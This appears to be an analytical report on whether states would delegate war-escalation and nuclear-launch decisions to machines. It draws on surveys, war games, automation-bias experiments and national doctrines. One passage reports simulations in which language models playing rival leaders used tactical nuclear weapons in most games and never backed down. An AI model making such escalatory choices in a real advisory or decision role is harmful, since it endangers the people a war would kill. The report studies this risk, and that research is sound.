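No government in these cases let a machine decide to start or widen a war. Pilots and planners let machines steer to a target, sometimes rank targets, and in one unconfirmed test choose whom to kill within a small area. This all happened in wars that leaders had already begun. Picking the wrong Russian truck near Bakhmut is a mistake, but it does not cross a limit that either side regards as important.

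The war in Ukraine does have such limits, and people rather than machines seem to have decided when to cross them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones alarmed American officials by damaging a radar at Armavir that is part of Russia's nuclear warning system. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russia's long-range bombers at their bases. Its security service said some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, but Ukraine's leaders had ordered the attack, and people had spent more than a year choosing the bases and planning it.

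Machines can also cross a limit by accident. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied fighters shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had sent drones off course. If jamming was the cause, an ordinary navigation error brought Russian weapons into contact with NATO aircraft, and people on both sides had to decide how much the incursion meant.

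After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine still officially requires a person to verify the target. If armies were reluctant to delegate only in peacetime, a country that is outnumbered and fighting to survive should be the first to lose that reluctance. Kostiuk and colleagues found that soldiers at the front remained cautious about swarms, despite successful demonstrations, because of their cost, unreliable communications and the difficulty of using AI in fast-changing combat. One reading is that urgency has made armies tolerate more error in hitting targets, but that they still leave the larger decisions to people.

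But some of this restraint may just reflect the limits of the technology. CSIS gave immature technology, AI in particular, as the main reason that real autonomy had not reached the battlefield. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likewise described hardware limits as central to the problem. If an army can't yet buy a dependable autonomous drone, we can't tell whether it would refuse one. CSIS did find that the long-term plan was to automate everything except the decision to engage. That is better evidence of intent, but the plan is unwritten and officers could revise it.

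Critics reply that habits formed in war persist after the emergency. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before anyone has formally approved it, and that a software update can spread the change across many units at once. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, published in AI Frontiers, describes a race to the bottom in norms.

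Some wartime practices have outlasted their wars, which gives the critics some support. The US Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode outlasted the war that had made it necessary. German submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning helped bring the United States into the First World War, but the US Navy ordered the same kind of campaign against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Poison gas did not last in the same way. Armies used it widely between 1915 and 1918, but the main armies in Europe did not use it against one another in the next war. The submarine seems the closer comparison for drones that keep working despite jamming, because these drones are useful every day, whereas gas had proved unpleasant and not very decisive.

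A ceasefire would test the critics' argument. Suppose Russia and Ukraine stop fighting and both leave drones along the line, with software that attacks any armored vehicle in a given square. During the war, the drones had authority to strike a chosen kind of target. After the ceasefire, a drone that found a tank in the wrong place could restart the war, even though nobody had changed its code or given it new authority.

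## What do experiments and war games show about willingness to delegate?

Governments have hardly ever had to decide in a crisis whether to let a machine start or widen a war, so there is little history to study. Researchers have instead surveyed officers about which machines they would trust, and run war games to see what people choose in invented crises. The surveyed officers were mostly cautious, more so than war-game players who thought their nuclear weapons were about to stop working.

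### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. The military draws its generals and admirals from these schools. *Trust but Verify*, his summary of the work for the Modern War Institute, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes one of the experiments, in which each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, its purpose, how much control people kept and how many civilians it killed. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

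Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell further when an autonomous machine carried out strikes. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

This supports the skeptics only modestly. Since 0.5 is the middle of the scale, the officers on average still leaned slightly toward trusting autonomous technology. They cared far more about civilian deaths than about autonomy. Going from the fewest deaths to the most cut trust by 0.31, while going from shared control to full autonomy cut it by 0.09. This resembles the Navy's acceptance of the CAPTOR mine and the Pentagon's rejection of LOCAAS, where the chance of hitting the wrong thing seems to have mattered more than autonomy. The officers also trusted a technology about equally whether allies or rivals had adopted it, which is evidence against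 the idea that fear of an arms race drove their views.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but none of the descriptions involved a decision to start or widen a war. Of all the surveys, a second experiment at the same two colleges comes closest to addressing escalation authority, and its results favor the skeptics. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, varied whether an AI system made battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. Compared with a group that read neither detail, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower for strategic decisions under human oversight.

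The same experiment showed that officers will support machines they don't trust. Their support for AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5 percent higher than the comparison group's, and clearly higher than their trust in it. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said he thinks senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders call the technology essential to beating an adversary. If he is right, an officer's private distrust may do little to keep a weapon out of service.

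Younger people may be less cautious. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey on AI's features to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed most to the mission. They may become more cautious with experience. Neither sample represents the whole US military, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis.

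Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied people with a more immediate stake, the controllers and observers who direct air strikes for ground troops. According to the Modern War Institute, they trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops were under fire, although drone operators contested the finding. Danger made these soldiers want a person nearby, whereas according to the argument from speed, it should push armed forces toward machines. But these drones have remote pilots, so the survey measured trust in remote crews more than trust in software. The soldiers could also imagine having either aircraft, while a commander whose radio links are jammed may have only an autonomous machine.

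### Players who feared losing their nuclear weapons

The main evidence on nuclear delegation comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports on a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. The venues included the Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons. More than half of the players were senior professionals, and about 16 percent had nuclear expertise.

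Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power whose equally strong neighbor was trying to take a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising there. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably keep the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for a while. They told others that the neighbor had such a weapon to use against them. The remaining teams were told either that both sides had the weapon or nothing about it.

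| What the researchers told the team it had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Fear of losing their weapons did not make teams fire first. In the teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought it had made them more restrained, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. In another case, the rest of the team "overruled and impeached" a player who, as head of government, had pushed for nuclear use. The table shows no nuclear use by teams that had only the vulnerability, but if the four groups were about the same size, there were fewer than 30 such teams, so the true rate could still be about 10 percent.

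Many vulnerable teams also gave launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate it, to make sure they could retaliate even if the neighbor cut their communications. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system, even one that killed nobody. A third would announce that every nuclear site could launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Under the last two plans, a cyberattack or a conventional defeat could have started a nuclear war without a further decision by the cabinet.

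These players faced the same problem as Eisenhower and the Soviet General Staff, and some seem to have gone further. Several teams also hoped that announcing the change would deter the neighbor from using its cyber weapon.

Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams automated. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider recalls that players in many games wanted to automate launch completely, with algorithms deciding when to strike back, but usually did not explain how. The written plans are ambiguous. A team that wanted to bring its command system "to an autonomous level" may have meant either software or crews who would act on their own after disconnecting from a hacked network. The game is good evidence that vulnerability leads people to give up central control, but weaker evidence that they would give that control to a machine.

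The researchers also deliberately made the vulnerability extreme. A real command system with several independent backups would be much harder to cut off, and its owner would have less reason to panic. Scholars still disagree about how much cyber threats endanger nuclear stability. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) described the field's views of when and why they do as "rife with contradictory suppositions".

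### Would an automated threat work?

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested their argument that automation can make nuclear threats more effective. They asked members of the British public and members of parliament how they would react to such a threat.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European members if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The table shows how the automated version changed people's answers.

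| Respondents | Thought Russia likelier to carry out the threat | Less willing to defy the threat | Thought a nuclear accident likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No | Yes, by 9 points | No clear difference |

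In 2023 the researchers told respondents explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the two later studies because it might have exaggerated the effect. Each member of the public read one version of the scenario, but each politician read both. This provides more data from a small sample, though it also makes it easier for the politicians to guess what the researchers are comparing.

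The politicians put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were more inclined to back down when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate in the automated case, because nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

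All of these people were targets of the threat, and none had to decide whether to automate their own country's weapons. The study therefore shows a possible incentive to delegate but doesn't directly measure willingness. The incentive also looks small compared with the risk of an accidental nuclear war. It would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, while a real government would have to guess.

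The result about accidents is harder for the skeptics to explain. They expect fear of accidents to stop leaders from automating, but the politicians did not think the automated system was clearly more likely to cause one. The politicians may have trusted Russia to test it properly, as the researchers suggest, or they may have thought a nuclear threat under Putin's personal control was already dangerous enough.

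### Deferring to advice within seconds

Automation bias can also give a machine effective control without anyone deciding to hand it over. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

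Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Very few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions about it correctly.

That pattern suggests training might protect officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were also about 25 or younger and had been to university. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice.

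The cadets were less easily swayed, changing their answer after 14 percent of recommendations, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in development, while this made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft and so had less need of advice. In the practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The result is therefore encouraging about officers doing a task they have mastered. But an officer judging whether a strange radar track is the start of a war may be more like the civilians, because nobody gets much practice at that.

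The cadets' respect for testing could also mislead them. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was on average no more accurate than the other. Trusting it was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the result shows how a reputation for thorough testing can lead people to trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors from overtrusting an aid when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

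### When machines play

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an earlier RAND war game about a future confrontation in East Asia. Both sides already relied heavily on autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended.

The first finding is troubling for the skeptics because the players treated human control as something to bargain with. A commander who wants to look determined may give machines more freedom even while distrusting them. But this was one exploratory game, so it shows how such escalation could happen, not how often it would.

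*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later simulations may be just as sensitive to their setup.

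In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in to its opponent, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to retreat. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

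That 95 percent can't fairly be compared with the 9 percent of human-led games that included nuclear use in Schneider's second scenario, because Payne's models moved repeatedly against a live opponent, while the human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario and never saw a reply. Even a player with only a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each move would use them in about 78 percent of games lasting 16 moves.

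Newer models have replaced all three that Payne used, and may behave differently. His results also can't show whether people would hand a decision to a model, only what might follow if they did. An officer who knew of the results would have a good reason to refuse to delegate. But a government could still use such a model as an adviser, and the aircraft experiments suggest that some of the people it advised would change their minds.

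### What a game can tell us about a crisis

War games are best for comparing conditions. Schneider and colleagues assigned the cyber weapons and vulnerabilities at random, so the differences between their groups probably come from those conditions and not from the players' personalities. In their game, which lasted about three hours, players had to argue in groups, as a real cabinet would. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real".

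The rates are much less reliable. Players would not die if their team chose badly, and none had spent a career being told what a nuclear weapon does to a city and then had to order a launch. Most were also not the kind of people who would make these decisions in a real crisis.

Players also bring their own assumptions. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams that had no cyber weapon included one in their plan anyway. In a real crisis, an official would presumably have told the cabinet that the weapon did not exist.

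The same problem affects the plans for automatic launch. A team in a war game can automate a nuclear arsenal by writing one sentence, but real leaders who panicked during a crisis would not have time to build such a system. They could only switch on one that already existed, as the Soviet General Staff could with Perimeter. The games are therefore a better guide to the danger of having an automatic system ready than to the chance that somebody would improvise one.

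### Does reluctance survive pressure?

Time pressure alone has not clearly overcome people's reluctance to delegate in these studies. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice fairly well with only seconds to look at each aircraft. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of poor visibility. Judging a picture in seven seconds with nothing at stake is also a poor test of how people would act with seven minutes to respond to an apparent missile attack.

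Vulnerability had a larger effect. Players who feared for their command systems became less willing to use nuclear weapons themselves, but some became more willing to let a subordinate or a machine use them later. These reactions are compatible because a leader who refuses to fire first still wants to be certain of retaliating, and delegation seems to offer that certainty. This fits Horowitz's distinction between secure and insecure nuclear powers.

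The officers in Lushenko's surveys distrusted machines that made strategic decisions, but he did not ask whether they would accept one if their communications were about to fail. Schneider's war-game players faced that threat, but many of them had never served in the armed forces. The two groups may therefore have answered differently as much because of their backgrounds as because of the threat.

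A better test would give war college officers the vulnerable side of Schneider's game and have them choose among three options: authorizing a subordinate to launch, switching on an automatic trigger, or keeping control and accepting the risk that no order would get through. Past choices suggest that many would pick the subordinate, which would still give up central control but leave the decision to a person who could hesitate. Eisenhower made that choice, and by the better-supported account the Soviet high command insisted on keeping a crew in Perimeter's bunker.

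## Do China, Russia and other powers share this reluctance?

Most of the evidence for reluctance comes from the United States, but a flash war would require a chain reaction between automated forces on at least two sides. If only one side automated, the other would face a faster opponent and have reason to automate too. In the assurance game described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will do the same. The skeptics' argument therefore holds only if reluctance is common among the major armed forces and each force believes that the others share it.

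Restraint is harder to count on from several rivals than from one. Suppose American planners are 80 percent sure that China will hold back from letting machines escalate, and equally sure of Russia and North Korea. If the three choose independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The United States could automate its defenses against one rival and not the others, but a navy that has written such software for one ocean could easily use it in another.

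### The Party's army

China's leadership is so anxious about its own generals that it would not casually let software decide to start a war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party rather than the state. In most units a political commissar shares command with the military commander, and a Party committee makes the major decisions. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that runs the whole army. In 2023 he replaced the two top officers of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and he has purged other senior generals since.

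The Party has nevertheless accepted looser control when its weapons seemed too slow to launch. For decades China stored most of its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, so nobody could launch quickly or without permission. Western analysts believe it now keeps some warheads on missiles in peacetime, which its move toward launching on warning would require. As far as outsiders know, people would still order and carry out any launch.

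### Doubts in Chinese journals

Chinese officers and defense scholars have published many of the same worries as American skeptics. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the other authors were defense engineers or civilian academics.

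Many Chinese authors doubted that commanders could explain, predict or control what an AI system does. Some warned that losing control of one could escalate a conflict, and others that overreliance could lead to automation bias. One article singled out nuclear command and early warning as risky uses for algorithms that nobody can explain. Several authors thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. China also has little combat data to train AI on, because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Experts at a naval academy complained that some of the military's data was still on paper.

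Bresnick found that, despite these doubts, the authors seemed to favor developing the weapons because AI offered the PLA its best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

More recent Chinese authors seem less worried. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many were about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Two authors from an air defense brigade in the command that faces Taiwan described software that would assign targets to weapons by itself, "autonomously closing the kill chain". A major general looked forward to "instant kills". Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI systems acting out of control, both of which Western authors routinely raise.

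Chinese officers may have become more confident, but the two studies also drew on different kinds of writing. Bresnick chose articles about obstacles and included scholars who study strategic stability. Many of the later articles were engineering papers on problems such as tracking a ship, which wouldn't normally discuss nuclear war. The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Censorship may explain some of it too, since Xi has made military AI a priority and an officer who doubts it in print takes a risk.

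Neither set of articles shows what the PLA would do in a crisis. Bresnick does not claim that their writers influence policy, and many of them would not know about secret programs. In an earlier study of 58 Chinese articles, CSET also called official high-level strategic plans poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice.

### Machines for weak commanders

The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare. First it mechanized its forces, then it connected them with information networks, and now it wants AI to process the information and speed up decisions. As of 2024 it had not published official guidance on how such a war would work.

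AI appeals to the PLA partly because of concerns about its own officers. For about a decade, Chinese military publications have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI-related products and services, and concluded that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for software to predict the course of political events, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

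The Party insists on command, but an army that buys software because it distrusts its officers' judgment can hardly expect those officers to overrule the software. The Party would keep formal control, while its officers' decisions would increasingly depend on the software's recommendations. *China Bets Big on Military AI* points out that centralized decision-making may also keep the PLA from making good use of such aids, since a fast recommendation is worth little to an officer who has to wait for permission. Both problems could occur on the same ship, whose captain might wait for Beijing to decide whether to open fire but rely on software to predict what an approaching drone will do.

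Chinese researchers are working on software to predict the intent of uncrewed systems, for example to distinguish a scout from an attacker or a decoy. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 article on the subject by four researchers at the PLA Air Force Engineering University. If Chinese rules of engagement resemble the American ones on hostile intent, a program that misreads a drone near Taiwan could give Chinese forces grounds to fire first.

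There is little evidence about what the PLA has fielded. Most of the requests were for small, quick projects, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which had produced anything that worked. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. Although the technology may allow this, the tests do not show how much freedom the PLA would give it.

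China's diplomacy also leaves it unclear whether the country shares this reluctance. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other criteria, nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

### Russia's loose idea of human control

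Russian officials endorse human control, but in loose terms. In a paper for the 2022 talks in Geneva, Russia proposed that a human operator "or" a higher-level control system should be able to change an autonomous weapon's mode or shut it down, which would let one machine supervise another. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in 2013 that fully robotic units able to fight independently might soon exist. Russia's official position on nuclear weapons is much stricter, and its published doctrine gives the president the decision to use them.

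Russia's conduct suggests that it tolerates unreliable machines in conventional war. In 2018 it tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria. Researchers from a Defense Ministry institute later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The next year, Russia announced that the army had taken it into service. The Uran-9 had remote operators, so this is weak evidence about autonomy, but it is hard to reconcile with the skeptics' premise that armed forces don't field what they can't rely on. The drones that reportedly choose their own targets in Ukraine also suggest that Russia tolerates unreliable machines.

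Perimeter is Russia's best-known case of automation in nuclear weapons, but the newer Poseidon raises a different problem. Poseidon, which President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself and destroy a coastal target. The president would presumably have to order its launch, so it would only carry out a decision that a person had already made. But at the roughly 70 knots that analysts often estimate, it would take nearly two days to travel 3,700 miles, and a war could end in that time. Radio barely penetrates deep water, and Russia has not said whether anyone could call the torpedo back.

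Russia seems to control the order to start a nuclear war more tightly than it limits what machines do in a war already under way. This is somewhat reassuring about escalation authority, but the evidence is largely doctrine, and outsiders cannot inspect how the Russian command system would work in an emergency.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea is the only government known to have written an automatic nuclear strike into its law, which it did on September 8, 2022. If a hostile attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces, the law provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an operation plan decided in advance. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that this provision was new, but that Kim Jong Un already had sole authority over nuclear use.

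The North Korean clause sets a much broader condition than Perimeter, which was meant to act only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff. The clause requires only that an attack endanger the command system, which a few conventional missiles or perhaps a cyberattack could do. A person or machine would also have to judge whether the danger was great enough.

Specialists disagree about whether the clause refers to a machine or to other people. The South Korean defense researcher Lee Sangkyu argues in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for APLN, a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific region, that it probably refers to a machine like Perimeter. He thinks it would be an "excessive interpretation" to assume that Kim had given the authority to other people. He expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term, depending on its technology.

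38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from a website that specializes in North Korea, reads the clause as standing orders to people. Kim might record an order in advance, to be sent to military commanders if he feared that an attack was about to remove him from command. The analysis cites another part of the law, which sets up a command organization to assist Kim from decision to execution. It also concludes that the plan would leave surviving leaders little room to reconsider. Officers would still have to launch the missiles, but they would be carrying out a decision Kim had made before the crisis had fully developed.

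Britain handles the same danger with standing orders. Each prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letter is kept in a safe on board. This arrangement isn't generally considered a doomsday machine, because the commander must first establish that Britain has been destroyed and can take time to do so. The North Korean law calls for an immediate strike, so even if the order goes to people, they don't have that time.

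North Korea's constitutional revision in March 2026 makes the reading about people somewhat more likely. Article 89 now explicitly gives Kim command over the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organization. South Korea's government released a version of the text in May. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published the full text itself in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's report that this text is consistent with the version Seoul had obtained.

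Fox News most likely confused this constitutional revision with the 2022 law in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*. The automatic-strike clause quoted in the article nearly matches the wording of that law, and Article 89, as translated, mentions delegation but no automatic strike.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes the constitutional revision as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. It suggests that Kim wants to make a strike on him less useful to an enemy and to keep mobile launchers usable after they lose contact with headquarters. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the revision probably just made public an arrangement that had existed for years.

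If North Korea already had a reliable automatic trigger, Kim would have less need to delegate. But the two provisions could also work together. Kim can delegate under Article 89 only while he is alive and able to communicate, whereas the automatic clause would cover a surprise attack that killed him.

Most of the evidence available to outsiders suggests that North Korea would rely on people to launch a nuclear counterattack. North Korean state media reported an exercise in April 2024 in which rocket units practiced switching to a nuclear counterattack after an alert. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) finds that recent exercises show skill in authenticating orders, which matters most when crews receive orders from someone else. An automatic system would also need sensors that could distinguish an attack on the command system from a power cut or a broken cable, and North Korea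 has weak early warning. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret automatic trigger, but North Korea would have good reason to publicize one, since a trigger can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. Deterrence would also give North Korea a reason to hint at a trigger it hadn't built.

### Pakistan's short-range missiles

Pakistan faces a similar pressure near the front line. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 40 miles, meant to stop an Indian armored attack. With such a short range, the missile has to stay close to the fighting. If Indian tanks broke through 20 miles away and advanced at ten miles an hour, they would reach the launcher in two hours. In that time, a request would have to reach the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, and an order would have to come back, possibly over jammed radios.

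Giving the local commander authority in advance would remove the delay, but it would also let a colonel start a nuclear war over a battle he might be misreading. Pakistani officials maintain that control always remains central. There was no public sign that they changed this in May 2025, when Pakistan and India attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days, though Indian tanks did not invade. The temptation in Pakistan is to delegate to a subordinate, and automation has little to do with it.

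### Do rulers who fear a mutiny prefer machines?

Two theories make opposite predictions about whether dictators will let machines decide to use force. According to one, rulers who distrust their officers will also distrust machines, because they dislike anything that can use force without their order. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear a coup often centralize command and restrict training, even though their armies then fight worse.

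According to the other theory, these rulers will prefer machines because machines do not mutiny. A general with nuclear authority could ignore an order, bargain with the enemy or turn on the ruler. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green suggested in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that authoritarian leaders might find automation attractive for this kind of reason.

A little algebra shows how this depends on the vulnerability of the arsenal. Let *s* be the chance that a ruler survives an attack for long enough to order retaliation. If the ruler does not, let *o* be the chance that officers with standing orders retaliate, and *m* the chance that an automatic trigger does. Retaliation then has a probability of *s* + (1 − *s*) × *o* with officers, and *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m* with the trigger. The trigger's advantage is the difference:

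(1 − *s*) × (*m* − *o*).

It is large only if the ruler is vulnerable and distrusts the officers. The table uses invented figures and assumes the trigger works 95 percent of the time.

| Situation | Ruler's order only | Officers with standing orders | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable ruler (*s* = 30%), loyal officers (*o* = 80%) | 30% | 86% | 96.5% |
| Vulnerable ruler (*s* = 30%), doubtful officers (*o* = 20%) | 30% | 44% | 96.5% |
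| Secure ruler (*s* = 95%), doubtful officers (*o* = 20%) | 95% | 96% | 99.8% |

When officers are loyal, standing orders provide most of the benefit of a machine without the risk that sensors will start a war. Eisenhower was in roughly this position. Pakistan may be too, since its army largely runs the nuclear program and has little reason to distrust its own officers. China's leaders distrust their officers, but their growing arsenal is becoming harder to destroy, so an automatic trigger would gain them little. Putin had good reason to worry about loyalty after the Wagner mercenary group marched on Moscow in June 2023, but Russia's submarines and mobile missiles make a disarming strike very unlikely.

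North Korea comes closest to the middle row. According to a 2022 analysis by 38 North, Kim has replaced senior commanders much more often than his father and grandfather did, and an enemy might hope to disable the whole arsenal by killing him. If vulnerability and distrust together push a state to automate, North Korea should be the first to do it, and it is the one whose law provides for an automatic strike. This is a single case, however, and it fits the theory well only if the law refers to a machine. If Kim chose standing orders instead, even the ruler with the most to gain from an automatic trigger preferred to rely on people to launch.

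The algebra also leaves out accidents. A mistaken launch would probably lead to North Korea's destruction, so Kim has more to fear from a faulty trigger than almost anyone. This is the best reason to think he would refuse an automatic trigger, or keep it switched off outside a crisis as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

Rulers who fear their officers do seem to like machines that monitor them. Some of the Chinese requests were for software that would score personnel on the risky websites they had registered with and give early warning about them. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the people monitored were soldiers or civilians. A dictator who wants a lot of automated monitoring may still not want any machine that can fire a weapon.

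An automatic trigger would also not fully remove the risk of mutiny, because people would still have to write and maintain the software and guard the switch. Leaders would depend less on the loyalty of many launch crews and more on that of a small group who could disable the whole system or set it off.

A coup would be especially dangerous because plotters usually try to seize the leader and cut communications, and a machine could confuse this with a foreign attack on the command system. North Korea's law limits the automatic strike to attacks by hostile forces, but sensors that detect a lost connection and an explosion near the palace cannot identify who caused them, though an officer who knew the plotters might guess.
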